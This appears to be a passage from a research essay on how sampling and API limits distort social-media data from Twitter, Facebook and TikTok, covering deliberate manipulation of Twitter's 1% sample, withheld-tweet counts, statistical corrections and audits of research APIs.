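Scheduled posting was common enough to show up in Twitter's total traffic. Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues (2023), in *Just Another Day on Twitter*, found that the first minute of each hour had 15.5% more tweets than the minute before, most likely because of bots and scheduled posts. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) reports a similar jump of 14% in the first second of each minute, based on the posting times TikTok lists for its videos. The times in the video IDs show no such jump, perhaps because they record when a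 user sets up a scheduled post. Scheduled posts could therefore distort a sample selected by time, depending on which of the two times the company used.

### Filling the sample on purpose

A program can also hit the window on purpose. Morstatter, Dani and colleagues sent tweets at known milliseconds and read the arrival times from the IDs Twitter returned. The average delay was 171 milliseconds, so a program would need to post at about millisecond 490 to arrive at millisecond 661, the middle of the window. Their program recalculated the delay from its last three tweets and adjusted its timing to match. In five trials of 100 tweets each, an average of 82% of the tweets entered the 1% sample.

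Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter tried this on a larger scale in late October and early November 2016, just before the US presidential election. They posted about 21,000 tweets from 100 accounts, using a single office computer. The 1% sample included 15,207 of these tweets, whereas random selection would have included about 210.

In one run, the researchers posted 2,000 tweets with the hashtag #trump, and 1,222 entered the sample, quadrupling the hashtag's apparent activity. Anyone who multiplied the sample count by 100 to estimate the hashtag's total would have overestimated it by about 120,000 tweets. If activity was four times its normal level over the whole run, other users contributed about 400 tweets to the sample, or about 40,000 on Twitter. The planted tweets would then have made up three quarters of the hashtag's tweets in the sample but about 5% in the complete log.

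The planted tweets consisted of the hashtag and random cheerful words such as "goodness" and "sunniest". As a result, a widely used program that measures emotion by counting words gave #trump a positive-emotion score ten times higher in the sample. In another run, with the Clinton supporters' hashtag #imwithher, the researchers varied the number of tweets over time so the rise and fall would look natural. They later deleted all the tweets and published the IDs of those in the sample so other researchers could remove them from their data.

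Someone with access to the Firehose could have spotted the false surge by comparing it with the 1% sample. Collecting the sample a second time would not have revealed the surge as false, because every copy contained the same planted tweets.

### Accounts that were already over-represented

To find out whether anyone else had been doing this, Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter examined the 1,000 accounts with the most tweets in the 1% sample in October and November 2016. Twitter allowed ordinary accounts 2,400 tweets a day, so about 24 would appear in the sample. The researchers looked for accounts with 48 or more sampled tweets on at least seven of the 61 days.

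They put the chance of one such day at 0.3% for an account posting at the limit. That is about right for an account that posts 1,000 tweets and has 20 selected. For an account at the limit of 2,400 tweets, with 48 selected, the binomial distribution gives about one in 100,000. At that probability, even three such days would be very unlikely to happen by chance to any account on Twitter, so the seven-day threshold may have missed some accounts.

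They also checked whether each account's tweets arrived at suspiciously regular times. For this they used the academic 10% sample, divided its 100 milliseconds into ten equal slots, and calculated a score called normalised entropy:

η = −(Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / log₂ 10

Here pᵢ is the share of the account's tweets in slot i. The score is 1 if the tweets are spread evenly over the slots and 0 if they are all in one. An account with half its tweets in one slot and the rest spread evenly over the other nine would score 0.78. The researchers gave tweets random arrival times and got scores between 0.985 and 1, so they treated any lower score as suspicious.

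They found five accounts that were probably cheating, which all posted thousands of links to websites. Another 11 accounts were run by programs that posted on a schedule and hit the sampling window by accident. A further 39 belonged to companies or promoted products. Their timing was normal, but they posted far more than the daily limit, apparently with Twitter's permission. One of them, a credit card company, posted at least 10,000 tweets on several days.

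The company accounts are a problem for researchers who want to use tweets to describe what people think, but they don't show a fault in the selection. If an account posts 10,000 tweets in a day, about 100 should be in a 1% sample, and a comparison with the Firehose would show nothing wrong.

Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter saw no sign of large-scale deliberate tampering, but they estimated that 1.3 to 2.2 million scheduled accounts were distorting the sample by accident. They multiplied Twitter's 328 million monthly users by an earlier estimate that 9% to 15% of accounts were bots, and by the 4.5% share of scheduled programs in their own data. But that 4.5% represents just 11 accounts, all among the 1,000 with the most tweets in the sample, so it is weak evidence about bots in general.

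### Selection that nobody can predict

The simplest remedy they proposed was for Twitter to draw a random number for each arriving tweet and keep the tweet with a probability of 1%. They recognised that Twitter might want several computers to select the same tweets independently, which requires a rule based on the tweet itself. In that case, Twitter could select tweets from scattered milliseconds and change those milliseconds regularly, using a signal that outsiders couldn't see. This would still leave some clumping, because some accounts had over 90% of their tweets in a single millisecond.

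Twitter could also use a hash function, which turns a tweet's text into a number that looks random, and keep the tweets whose numbers fell in a certain range. The researchers warned that this might accidentally bias the sample against certain words, languages or places. Identical texts would also produce identical numbers, so the sample would include either every copy of a spam message or none. Morstatter, Dani and colleagues had suggested changing the IDs instead, either by adding random digits to the arrival time or by generating the IDs in advance.

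On an ordinary day, the 1% sample probably gave a fair picture of what people were discussing on Twitter, and the four-hour check in 2013 found little wrong with it. But a check like that covers only the period the researchers examined, and its result will hold later only if nobody learns the selection rule and exploits it. If Twitter instead drew a random number after each tweet arrived, users would have no rule to exploit.

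With chat logs, the company being audited might choose the sample. If it knows in advance that an auditor will receive the conversations from certain milliseconds, accounts or days, it could apply stricter safety filters only to those conversations. The sample would then look safer than the service as a whole, and the auditor would need the complete log to detect the difference. A fixed time window could also mislead an auditor by accident if business customers run programs that send requests on a schedule.

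Twitter, renamed X in 2023, still describes its 1% and 10% feeds as random samples and now offers them only to enterprise customers. In *Decahose stream*, its documentation for the 10% feed, X says an algorithm "randomly selects the data" but doesn't explain how.

Twitter also appears to have selected tweets by the millisecond in its filtered stream. Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020), in *Variation across Scales*, studied tweets from October 2019 that matched a list of words linked to bullying. When the matches exceeded Twitter's limit, the filtered stream still carried all those that arrived in millisecond 657. The share it carried then fell steadily, to 6% at millisecond 550 of the next second. If the filtered stream already worked this way in 2013, it favoured the same milliseconds as the 1% sample it was compared with. That comparison could easily have missed a program whose tweets always arrived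 in millisecond 660, because both feeds would have over-represented it.

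## Rebuilding the complete Twitter stream without the Firehose

Wu and colleagues could see this pattern because they had collected nearly all the matching tweets, without buying the Firehose, and could compare them with the filtered stream. Twitter limited each connection separately, to 50 tweets a second (4.32 million a day) according to its documentation in March 2020. A second connection with the same request returned the same tweets, but a researcher could split a large request into several smaller ones and send each over its own connection, with its own limit. Sampson, Morstatter and colleagues had already tried this in *Surpassing the Limit* (2015).

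### Eight collectors and twelve

Wu and colleagues used the method to collect two large sets of tweets in late 2019. The first set was tweets containing any of 25 words from research on cyberbullying, which included "loser" and "slut" but also everyday words such as "should" and "live". The second was tweets with links to YouTube videos. For each set, one collector requested everything, as an ordinary researcher would have done, while others requested parts of it, divided by keyword and language. "Should" is so common that one collector tracked only English tweets containing it, and gathered 29.6 million. The researchers then merged the parts, removed duplicates and sorted the tweets by time.

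| Subject | Dates in 2019 | Collectors for the rebuilt log | Tweets in the rebuilt log | Tweets from one collector | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying words | 13–26 October | 8 | 114.5 million | 60.4 million | 52.7% |
| YouTube links | 6–19 November | 12 | 53.6 million | 49.1 million | 91.5% |

At the limit of 50 tweets a second, a collector would receive 60.5 million tweets in fourteen days, so the single collector for the bullying words was at the limit almost constantly. Tweets with YouTube links averaged 44 a second, and Twitter withheld some of them only at busy times.

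Splitting works only if every part stays below the limit. In these two cases, the rebuilt logs lacked only 0.04% and 0.14% of the matching tweets, by Twitter's own count. Wu, Rizoiu and Xie describe a harder case in *twitter sampling*, the page where they share their code and data. In late March 2020, their collectors gathered about 26 million tweets a day about COVID-19, six times what one connection could carry, and still missed an estimated 9%. Pfeffer and colleagues later divided the work by time instead of keyword. With 80 access keys and a separate task for each second, they gathered a full day of Twitter from September 2022, 375 million tweets.

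### Twitter's count of withheld tweets

The figures of 0.04% and 0.14% come from notices in which Twitter reported a running total of the tweets it had withheld. According to Twitter's *Streaming message types*, the count began when the connection opened, so if the total was 1,000 in one notice and 1,040 in the next, Twitter withheld 40 tweets in between.

A researcher can add these numbers to the count of tweets received to recover peaks that the limit had flattened. A post on the blog inkdroid (2019) does this for a September 2019 debate among Democratic presidential candidates. The blogger's collection rate rose to about 3,000 tweets a minute (50 a second) and stayed there until the debate ended. When the blogger added the number of withheld tweets, a peak appeared near the end, when Elizabeth Warren was describing her work as a teacher. The blogger warned that the accuracy of the notices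 was hard to judge without knowing more about Twitter's internal systems.

Wu and colleagues could check the counts in the notices because they had the withheld tweets. They divided their two fortnights of data into stretches that began and ended with a notice to the single collector and during which the split collectors received none. There were 1,871 such stretches for the bullying words and 253 for YouTube, lasting from a few seconds to several hours. For each stretch, they subtracted the count in the first notice from the count in the last and compared the result with the number of tweets the single collector had missed. The median error was below 0.05%.

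Sampson and colleagues distrusted the notices because their split collectors found up to twice as many tweets as the single collector's tweets and notices together implied. Wu and colleagues found a likely reason for the discrepancy in a set of YouTube tweets from September 2015. Twitter then sent up to four notices a second, and the totals in them went down as well as up, which a single running total can't do. They inferred that Twitter was running four counters, each for about a quarter of the stream.

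If 300,000 tweets match a request and Twitter delivers 100,000, the four counters split the 200,000 withheld tweets and each reaches about 50,000. A researcher who mistakes them for a single counter will think Twitter withheld only 50,000 tweets and estimate the total at 150,000, half the true number. To separate the counters, Wu and colleagues assigned each notice to the counter with the highest previous total below the new one. For example, if the counters stand at 100, 250, 400 and 900 and the next notice gives 410, it belongs to the third.

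They tested this repaired count against 30 minutes of the Firehose, obtained from a reseller. The number of tweets received from the filtered stream, plus the number listed as withheld in the notices, came within 0.68% of the Firehose's volume.

The extract supports the 2019 logs only indirectly. It dates from January 2017, and the comparison was between volumes, not individual tweets, so it confirmed the count but not the rebuilt logs. The count does agree with those logs. For the bullying words, the single collector's tweets and notices add up to 114.6 million, 0.08% more than the rebuilt log holds, and for YouTube the difference is 0.13%. But both the count and the logs could be too low if Twitter neither delivered nor counted some of the matching tweets. The extract makes this unlikely for early 2017. For late 2019, we have to assume that Twitter still counted every matching tweet, although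 it had changed the notices since then.

Even a perfect count of withheld tweets doesn't show what they contained. According to Twitter's documentation, the notices also don't show which search terms the withheld tweets matched. The total of 54 million for the bullying words would be the same whether the withheld tweets resembled the others or all came from one country. Similarly, if a chatbot company told an auditor exactly how many conversations it had left out of a sample, the auditor would know the sample's coverage but not whether the missing conversations were more harmful than the rest.

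### Where the losses fell

Twitter's limit stayed fixed while traffic rose and fell, so coverage dropped whenever people posted more. For the bullying words, the single collector received 78% of the matching tweets in the hour from 08:00 UTC and only 41% in the hour from 15:00. With a limit of 50 tweets a second, these percentages imply about 64 matching tweets a second in the first hour and 122 in the second. The YouTube collection was almost complete except between 08:00 and 17:00, and its coverage fell to 76% in the worst hour.

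Coverage fell even more steeply within each second, from 100% to 6%. Twitter seems to have started a new allowance of 50 tweets at millisecond 657 of each second and delivered every matching tweet until the allowance ran out, but Wu and colleagues did not try to establish the rule. Coverage varied much less from minute to minute.

A volume limit can also bias a sample by language. Japanese and Korean tweets made up 31.4% of the tweets with YouTube links, and almost half of them came between 6 p.m. and midnight local time, when the filtered stream was losing the most. The single collector received 89.0% of the Japanese and Korean tweets, compared with 92.9% of tweets in other languages. It received 80.9% of the Japanese and Korean tweets from those evening hours, which implies about 97% at other times, so the time of posting seems to explain the gap between languages.

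The share of Japanese and Korean tweets in the sample falls from 31.4% to about 30.5%. By Meng's identity, even this small drop means that 49 million tweets estimate the share only about as accurately as 2,500 randomly drawn tweets would.

Wu and colleagues found no such bias between types of tweet. The shares of original tweets, retweets, quotes and replies in the samples differed from those in the rebuilt logs by at most 0.41 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with the strong biases that Tromble and colleagues found in how Twitter treated retweets during two political events in 2017. Twitter may have changed its selection by 2019. Or biases in opposite directions may have cancelled out over two weeks, in which case they could still affect a study of a single evening.

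### Users who vanish from a sample

For some purposes, a researcher can ignore all this unevenness and pretend that Twitter tossed a weighted coin for each tweet. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli process. If r is the share of tweets that Twitter keeps, a user who posts n tweets is absent from the sample only when all n tosses go the wrong way:

probability of vanishing = (1 − r)ⁿ

For the bullying words, r was 52.7%, so a user with one tweet had a 47.3% chance of being missing from the sample. For a user with five tweets, the chance was 0.473⁵, or 2.4%.

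Most of the users missing from a sample of tweets are people who post few tweets. Of the 19.8 million users in the rebuilt log for the bullying words, 5.2 million, or 26%, did not appear in the single collector's sample. Those who did appear averaged 4.1 tweets each in the sample. A researcher who divided this average by the sample's coverage, to allow for the withheld tweets, would estimate 7.8 tweets per user, but the true average was 5.8.

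Far more users are missing entirely from smaller samples. In a random 1% sample, a user with five tweets has a 95% chance of being absent. If an auditor receives a random 0.1% of a chatbot's conversations, even someone with 100 conversations has a 90% chance of being absent.

Wu and colleagues tested the coin-toss model by applying it to the rebuilt log and comparing the result with the real sample. They looked at the share of users with at most one tweet, at most two, and so on. The model and the sample never differed by more than 0.06 percentage points for users, or 0.2 for hashtags. Users with 20 tweets in the rebuilt log had an average of 10.54 in the sample, as the model predicts. The fit was worse for more active users, probably because a person's habits matter more when they post hundreds of times at the same time of day.

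Researchers can also run the model backwards to estimate, from the sample alone, how many users are missing from it. Suppose that everyone posts either once or twice and that Twitter keeps half of all tweets. The sample contains 100 users with two tweets and 600 with one. A user who posted twice has a one in four chance of appearing twice, so about 400 users posted twice. Half of those 400 will appear once, which accounts for 200 of the 600. The other 400 posted only once, and since half of such users appear in the sample, about 800 people posted once in total. That makes 1,200 users, of whom 700 are in the sample and 500 are missing.

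Real users post any number of times, so the calculation needs more equations. If S(m) is the number of users who appear m times in the sample and T(k) is the number who really posted k times, then:

S(m) = Σ C(k, m) rᵐ (1 − r)ᵏ⁻ᵐ T(k)

The sum runs over every k from m upwards, and C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m tweets out of k. Wu and colleagues wrote this equation for each m from 1 to 100 and solved for the values of T, requiring that none be negative and that they fall as k rises. The last column of the table shows the totals implied by their estimates for the bullying words. For tweets, the total is the notices added to what the collector received.

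| Millions of | Rebuilt log | Sample | Estimate without the rebuilt log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 114.5 | 60.4 | 114.6 |
| Users | 19.80 | 14.65 | 19.83 |
| Hashtags | 1.166 | 0.880 | 1.163 |
| Web links | 0.468 | 0.284 | 0.465 |

### Rankings

The coin-toss model works for users as a group, but the share of tweets that reached the sample varied widely between individual accounts. WeltRadio was the 50th most active account in the rebuilt log but the 15th in the sample. It posted mostly between millisecond 657 and the end of each second, and the sample included 79.1% of its tweets. Another account posted mainly in the hours after 12:00 UTC, when coverage was low. The sample included only 36.5% of its tweets, and it fell from 42nd place to 66th.

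Wu and colleagues corrected the ranking by weighting each tweet by the inverse of the coverage when it was posted, so a tweet from an hour with 41% coverage counts as 2.4 tweets. Their coverage rates combined the hour, minute, second and millisecond. The correction returned WeltRadio to 50th place and moved the other account up to 52nd, still ten places too low. Across the 100 most active users, Kendall's correlation with the true ranking rose from 0.73 to 0.85.

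They write that they took these rates from the notices. But in 2019 Twitter sent at most one notice a second, so calculating rates for each millisecond requires more information, which a researcher could get from the sample. Tweets arrive about evenly over the second, so if few of the received tweets have a certain millisecond in their timestamps, coverage at that millisecond must be low.

Chance also makes the ranking less accurate, especially for less active users. People with 40 tweets were in the top 2.0% of all users, and the sample put them in the top 2.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. Those with five tweets were in the top 20.4%, and the sample put them in the top 22.6%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

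The weighting assumes that whether Twitter included a tweet depended only on its time, which every tweet shows, and not on its subject. It therefore relies on Rubin's weaker condition for missing data.

### Networks and retweet chains

Morstatter and colleagues had found that analysing the filtered stream misidentified many of the leading users in a retweet network. Wu and colleagues studied how sampling affects the structure of networks. They first linked each user to the hashtags that user had used, then used an algorithm to divide this network into six clusters. Three clusters stayed recognisable in the sample: one about politics, one about Korean pop music and one built around the bullying words. The other three, including a second political cluster, broke up and mixed.

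All six clusters lost a similar share of their members, between 28% and 34%. The three that survived had denser connections, so more of their links were also supported by other tweets. Wu and colleagues didn't repeat the clustering on random draws, so some of the damage may be due only to the sample's size.

They also mapped who retweeted whom. The network has a central core of users who can all reach one another by following the direction of the retweets. In the sample, 2.2% of the core's members were missing, compared with 19% to 38% of users in the other parts of the network. People in the core tend to post a lot, and 2.2% is roughly the chance that someone with five tweets would be missing. But about a quarter of the core's members stayed in the sample and dropped out of the core, because they lost the links that let others reach them. The share of users in fragments cut off from the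 main network was about a third higher in the sample, which made Twitter look more fragmented than it was.

Sampling affected retweet chains most. A chain is an original tweet together with its retweets, and if the original is missing, the researcher doesn't see the chain. The rebuilt log for the bullying words contained 3.0 million chains, while the sample contained 1.17 million. Only 508,000 of the sampled chains were complete, and nearly all of those were very short. Researchers often study chains with more than 50 retweets. The rebuilt log contained about 100,000 chains with at least 50 retweets, and the sample contained 29,577, none of them complete.

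The coin-toss model predicts this. A chain with 50 retweets stays intact only if the sample includes all 51 tweets. The chance of that is less than one in 100 trillion at 52.7% coverage, and about 1% at the 91.5% coverage of the YouTube sample.

The sample also makes tweets seem to spread more slowly than they did. The median time between one retweet and the next was 22.9 seconds in the rebuilt log and 105.7 seconds in the sample. If retweets came at regular intervals, losing 47% of them would nearly double the average gap. The median probably rose so much more because retweets come in bursts with long lulls, so a missing retweet often joins a short gap to a long one. A model of viral spread fitted to the sample would underestimate how fast tweets spread.

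Wu and colleagues measured a chain's potential audience by adding up the followers of everyone who retweeted it. Over the full two weeks, the sample captured less than 54.4% of the true audience for half of the chains. That is close to the sample's 52.7% coverage, so dividing the observed audience by 0.527 would give about the right answer for a typical chain, but it would often be badly wrong for a particular one, especially early on. After ten minutes, the sample captured less than a quarter of the true audience for 21% of chains and more than three quarters for 34%.

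### Corrections from the sample alone

The corrections that worked were all for counts, namely the volume of tweets, the number of users and the number of posts per user. These depend on how many tweets Twitter withheld and when, which a researcher could learn from the notices and the sample. Giving more weight to tweets from the busy hours should similarly correct the language bias, although Wu and colleagues did not try it. Correction made rankings more accurate but not exact.

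Weighting could not restore information that depended on particular missing tweets. A researcher can estimate that 5.2 million users are missing but can't find out who they were or what they wrote. If the only retweet that linked two groups is missing, giving other retweets more weight will not reconnect the groups. It also will not restore a missing step in a retweet chain.

*Estimating network degree distributions under sampling* (2013) describes a method for estimating, from a sample, how many members of a network have one link, two links and so on. On data from three older social networks, Friendster, Orkut and LiveJournal, the estimates were much closer to the truth than the raw samples were. The method estimates only these counts and does not recover who is linked to whom. The estimation problem is also often ill-posed, meaning that very different networks could have produced almost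 the same sample.

This difficulty grows as coverage shrinks, and Wu and colleagues tested their corrections on a sample with more than half of the tweets. Engineers who monitor internet traffic face the same task when they try to work out the original flows from a sample of a network's data packets. According to *Revisiting the Issues On Netflow Sample and Export Performance*, this has little or no practical use when the sample holds one packet in 100 or fewer. The example of the 1,200 users shows why. If Twitter had kept 1% of their tweets instead of half, the sample would contain about 16 users, almost certainly with one tweet each. A researcher could not tell whether they came from 1,600 people who had each posted once or from 800 who had each posted twice.

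## Checks on research data from Twitter, Facebook and TikTok

Academics had less need to collect tweets live after 2021, when Twitter opened its archive to them. Twitter's Academic API (application programming interface), a channel through which programs request data, let a researcher search all public tweets back to 2006 and download up to ten million a month. Pfeffer and colleagues couldn't compare the results with Twitter's own database, so they checked for completeness by looking for tweets they already knew existed.

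### Twitter's Academic API

They first posted 3,400 tweets of their own from ten accounts in two and a half hours, all containing the same random string of 42 characters. The Academic API returned every tweet, both soon afterwards and a day later, so the loss rate for tweets like these was probably no more than about 0.1%. This was an easy test, though, because the tweets were few and spread out.

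For a harder check, the researchers used an old collection of 165,267 tweets about 20 "online firestorms", or sudden waves of outrage, between 2011 and 2014. These tweets had been collected live from Twitter's 10% sample. In March 2022 the researchers searched the Academic API for the same hashtags, accounts and dates, and received 799,033 tweets. They then used tweet IDs to request each tweet in the old collection that the search had not returned. Twitter sent different error messages for tweets that no longer existed and tweets whose authors had hidden them from the public, so the researchers could tell the two apart.

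| Tweets in the old collection | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Returned by the search | 74,359 | 45.0% |
| No longer on Twitter | 66,278 | 40.1% |
| Hidden by their authors | 24,209 | 14.6% |
| Still public, but missed by the search | 421 | 0.3% |

Of the 74,780 old tweets that were still public, the search missed 0.6%. That is close to complete.

This test can reveal missing tweets but not tweets that shouldn't be in the results. Tweets from the old 10% sample made up 9.3% of the new results instead of the expected 10%, and chance would rarely shift that share by more than 0.1 percentage points. Either the old collection had gaps, or the new search returned some tweets that the old search would not have matched. Pfeffer and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility.

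The larger problem was the disappearance of tweets from Twitter itself. The researchers collected all the tweets from one second of each hour for a day, about 4,500 at a time, and repeated the searches daily. After 24 hours, 6.1% of the tweets had gone, and after ten days 10.8%. For tweets at least a month old, they fitted a curve to five years of data:

share still available = 0.46 + 0.40 × e^(−0.0017 × days)

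This gives 68% after one year and 46% after ten. Ten years is beyond the range of the data used to fit the curve, but the 46% is close to the 45% in the firestorm test.

A search of Twitter's archive returns only the tweets that remain, and the missing ones are not random. When Twitter suspended Donald Trump's account, his tweets and everyone's retweets of them disappeared from the archive. Pfeffer and colleagues warn that someone who searches old tweets for online abuse may be measuring how well Twitter removed it.

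Repeating the searches also showed that the first search, run ten seconds after posting, had missed 3.5% of the tweets available a day later. Most of the missing tweets came from early in a one-second interval, at millisecond 41 on average. About 80% of tweets from the first couple of milliseconds were missing at first, probably because Twitter's archive was still loading them. Twitter allowed searches after ten seconds, but the researchers recommended waiting 15 or 20.

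Academics can no longer run these tests for free. Twitter announced in early 2023 that its API would stop being free, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, and closed its Academic API later that year. The European Commission has since fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, in part for giving researchers too little access to its data.

### Facebook's missing users

Facebook gave academics totals instead of individual posts. *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of links that people saw and shared on the site, with figures broken down by month, country, age and gender. For the United States, the dataset adds "political page affinity", a score for users' political leaning based on the political pages they engage with. The first release covered 38 million links from January 2017 to July 2019, according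 to infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*. Academics received the data through Social Science One, a group that arranges access to company data.

In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the US figures it had given researchers left out about half of its US users, those without a political page affinity score. According to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), the data included only users who engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear.

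Researchers had used the data for about two years by then. The omission was hard to see because the dataset contained only group totals, to which Facebook had added random noise for privacy, so researchers could not count individual users. They also could not tell that a total was half its proper size without other figures to compare it with.

According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021), Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed that a dataset Facebook had given researchers didn't match its Widely Viewed Content Report, a public list of what the most people in the US had seen on the site. The dataset and the report covered the same activity, so a dataset missing half the users would show far fewer views for a popular link than the report did.

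How much the missing users affected a study depended on its question. Suppose misinformation made up 6% of the links seen by users with a score and 2% of those seen by everyone else, and that the two groups saw equally many links. The true figure would be 4%, but the dataset would show 6%. A comparison of left-wing with right-wing users would still be valid, because both groups had scores, but a comparison of the United States with France would be distorted, because Facebook had dropped users only from the US data.

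Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, who had studied US users from 2017 to 2019, added a note to their published paper saying that it described only the half of those users who had scores. They planned to redo the analysis when Facebook corrected the data. In *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen and colleagues (2021) had tested whether the same dataset was biased because Facebook left out links with fewer than 100 public shares. They compared its rate of fake news with the rate in a smaller, representative dataset. When they published the study, a few weeks before Facebook's announcement, they had not discovered that users were missing. They explain in an addendum that they accepted Facebook's invitation to find out how the error had affected their results.

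The 100-share threshold caused a separate distortion, which *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* identifies without comparing the dataset to an outside total. Between 2017 and 2021, the number of links in the dataset rose and fell in almost the same way in 46 countries, although their politics and news had little in common. The paper attributes this to changes in how Facebook ranked posts. If a change reduces sharing by 20%, a link that would have had 120 public shares gets 96 and never enters the dataset. A researcher might then conclude that people had lost interest in the news.

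### TikTok's Research API

TikTok launched its Research API in 2023 and extended it to Europe that July. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give researchers access to public data. Each user may make 1,000 API requests a day, each returning up to 100 videos.

*What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales, 2024) reports an early test in which the API returned at most 65% of the videos requested, and 577,517 in total instead of more than a million. According to TikTok's documentation, requests can fall short when the results include deleted or private videos. Such videos could account for the entire gap, since *Just Another Hour on TikTok* found that 23% of the posts requested had been deleted and another 23% were private. But a faulty API would also produce a shortfall, and researchers can't tell from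 the number of videos received which was the cause.

*Beyond the margin of error* (Pearson, Silver and colleagues, 2025) later compared data from TikTok's API with TikTok's website. Two teams with separate access accounts made the comparison independently, one using videos about tobacco and the other using videos about elections. In data from before July 2024, the API often gave view counts that were too low by several orders of magnitude, so a video with a million views might appear to have a few thousand. Some public videos were missing from the API, and the results of searches by account name contained errors.

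Darius (2024), in *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA*, describes the same fault in data on about 400 European political parties during the 2024 European Parliament elections. TikTok's API understated views and shares, and it added the number of times people had saved a video to the number of comments. The team noticed only because some figures looked wrong when they read through the data. They told TikTok, which promised to fix the fault, and by July the differences in a random sample of their videos were marginal. Darius advised anyone who had collected data between March and July to collect it again.

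A study published after a repair can still contain the old errors. Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias*, compared TikTok's API with two other sources for 14 comedians' videos and found that the API's view counts were too low. They had queried the API in April 2024, so this was probably the fault that TikTok later fixed. They also found that the API supplied transcripts for only about 10% of the videos, and more often for American men. Researchers would learn little from those transcripts about what the British women in the group talk about, and two of these women had no transcripts at all.

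The most detailed audit of missing videos came from AI Forensics, a European non-profit. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, started with about 260,000 links that TikTok users had donated from their own viewing histories. They worked as follows:

1. Request the details of every video from the API, 100 at a time. It returned nothing for 70,239 of them.
2. Visit the web pages of those videos to see which were still public.
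3. Request the public ones again in new batches, because a deleted video in a batch sometimes caused the API to leave out public ones as well.
4. Request those that were still missing one at a time, on two consecutive days. At 1,000 requests a day, this would take about 64 days for 32,000 videos.

Of the 70,239 videos, 36% were deleted or private, and the team eventually retrieved 18%. The team never retrieved the other 46%, which were public and made up about one in eight of all the donated links.

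Some of these losses had a clear pattern. The API excludes videos from Canada, as TikTok's documentation mentions. It also returned no advertisements and none of TikTok's own announcements, including a video by its chief executive with more than 30 million views. The team couldn't explain why about 15,000 other videos were missing. They identified 163 accounts that had at least five videos each in the donated links and none in the API. TikTok listed 90 of these accounts as Canadian.

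In a second test, which didn't rely on donations, the team spent a week in May 2025 recording the videos that TikTok recommended to logged-out visitors in Germany, then checked ten random posts by each creator. All ten were available for 69% of the 339 creators, and none were available for 1.5%, including the British newspaper *The Sun*. The team shared its report with TikTok before publication. TikTok agreed to a meeting but gave no public explanation. AI Forensics set up a public web page that checks ten of the missing videos every day.

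### The 2026 audits

For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) recorded every post that TikTok recommended to a test account in the weeks around the German election of February 2025. When they later requested those posts from TikTok's research API, they got about 75% of them. For Instagram, which is owned by Facebook's parent company Meta, they got about 50%, mainly because Meta then gave researchers full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered that threshold to 100, which would exclude only 2.5% of the posts.

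The quarter of TikTok posts missing from Bekavac and Mayer's data is close to the AI Forensics result, which is 22% if deleted and private videos are counted, but the causes may differ. More than half of the videos missing from the AI Forensics data were still public. In Bekavac and Mayer's data, 23% of the posts had disappeared from TikTok by 4 March, which could explain most of the gap.

Only 54% of political posts were still online in March, compared with 79% of other posts. These figures imply that political posts made up about 10% of what TikTok showed the account but only 7% of what remained. A researcher collecting the data in March would have underestimated the political share of the feed by almost a third, even with an API that returned every surviving video.

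*WhichTok?* (Jeon, Moy and colleagues, 2026) compared TikTok's Research API with Apify and Pyktok, two tools that copy data from TikTok's web pages. The researchers sent the same requests through all three for 30 days in August 2025. The results agreed for videos posted by a named account but were very different for hashtag and keyword searches, which returned videos from different periods and of different popularity. The researchers could not say which tool was closest to the truth, because no outsider has TikTok's complete log.

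*Just Another Hour on TikTok* describes how outside researchers rebuilt a small part of TikTok's complete record. They worked out how TikTok constructs its video IDs, which left 504 possible IDs for each millisecond, and requested all of the roughly 1.8 billion possible IDs for one hour of 10 April 2024. They estimate that this method finds over 99% of posts. People had created 12 million posts in that hour, and about 5 million were still available. Collecting these and a smaller set from the rest of the day took five months.

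Their view and like counts were distributed differently from those Corso and colleagues found through the Research API, possibly because of the API's errors. The comparison is loose because the two collections covered different periods. *The Tone of Awareness* (2026) describes the lack of a direct comparison between the API and a full sample as an important gap in the research.

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had breached their duty to give researchers access to data. Bekavac and Mayer note that the Commission cited tools that leave researchers with incomplete or unreliable data.

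### Known items and outside totals

A list of known items can expose entire categories of missing records, as the donated TikTok links did with advertisements. This works only if researchers can tell a withheld record from a deleted one. Twitter's error messages distinguished the two, but TikTok's API returned no reason for a missing record, so AI Forensics had to visit the web pages.

The failure rate applies only to items like those on the list. The donated links came from viewing histories, so they contain more advertisements and popular videos than a random selection of uploads would. The one-in-eight rate therefore describes what people watched. Planted items, by contrast, can underrepresent advertisements and popular videos. If researchers had posted 3,400 ordinary videos on TikTok from German accounts, the API might have returned them all while still omitting every advertisement.

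The list also needs to come from a source outside the system being tested. Pfeffer and colleagues ran their firestorm search on Twitter's paid Premium API as well, which returned 774,485 tweets. The Academic API's results lacked only 430 of these, or 0.06%. If the Academic API had missed the same share of all matching tweets, it would have lacked only about 440. But the two services probably searched the same archive, so a tweet missing from the archive would be missing from both. The Academic API's loss rate was ten times as high when measured against the old collection, which Twitter had delivered live.

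Comparing data with outside totals is a good way to catch large omissions, such as Facebook's omission of half of all US users. If Facebook had instead dropped 2% of users, small differences in how the two publications counted views would probably have hidden the omission, even if those users had seen half of all the misinformation on the site.

Bluesky, a smaller social network, avoids much of this difficulty by publishing a free live stream of all its public posts. Anyone can record the stream and check search results or a filtered feed against it.

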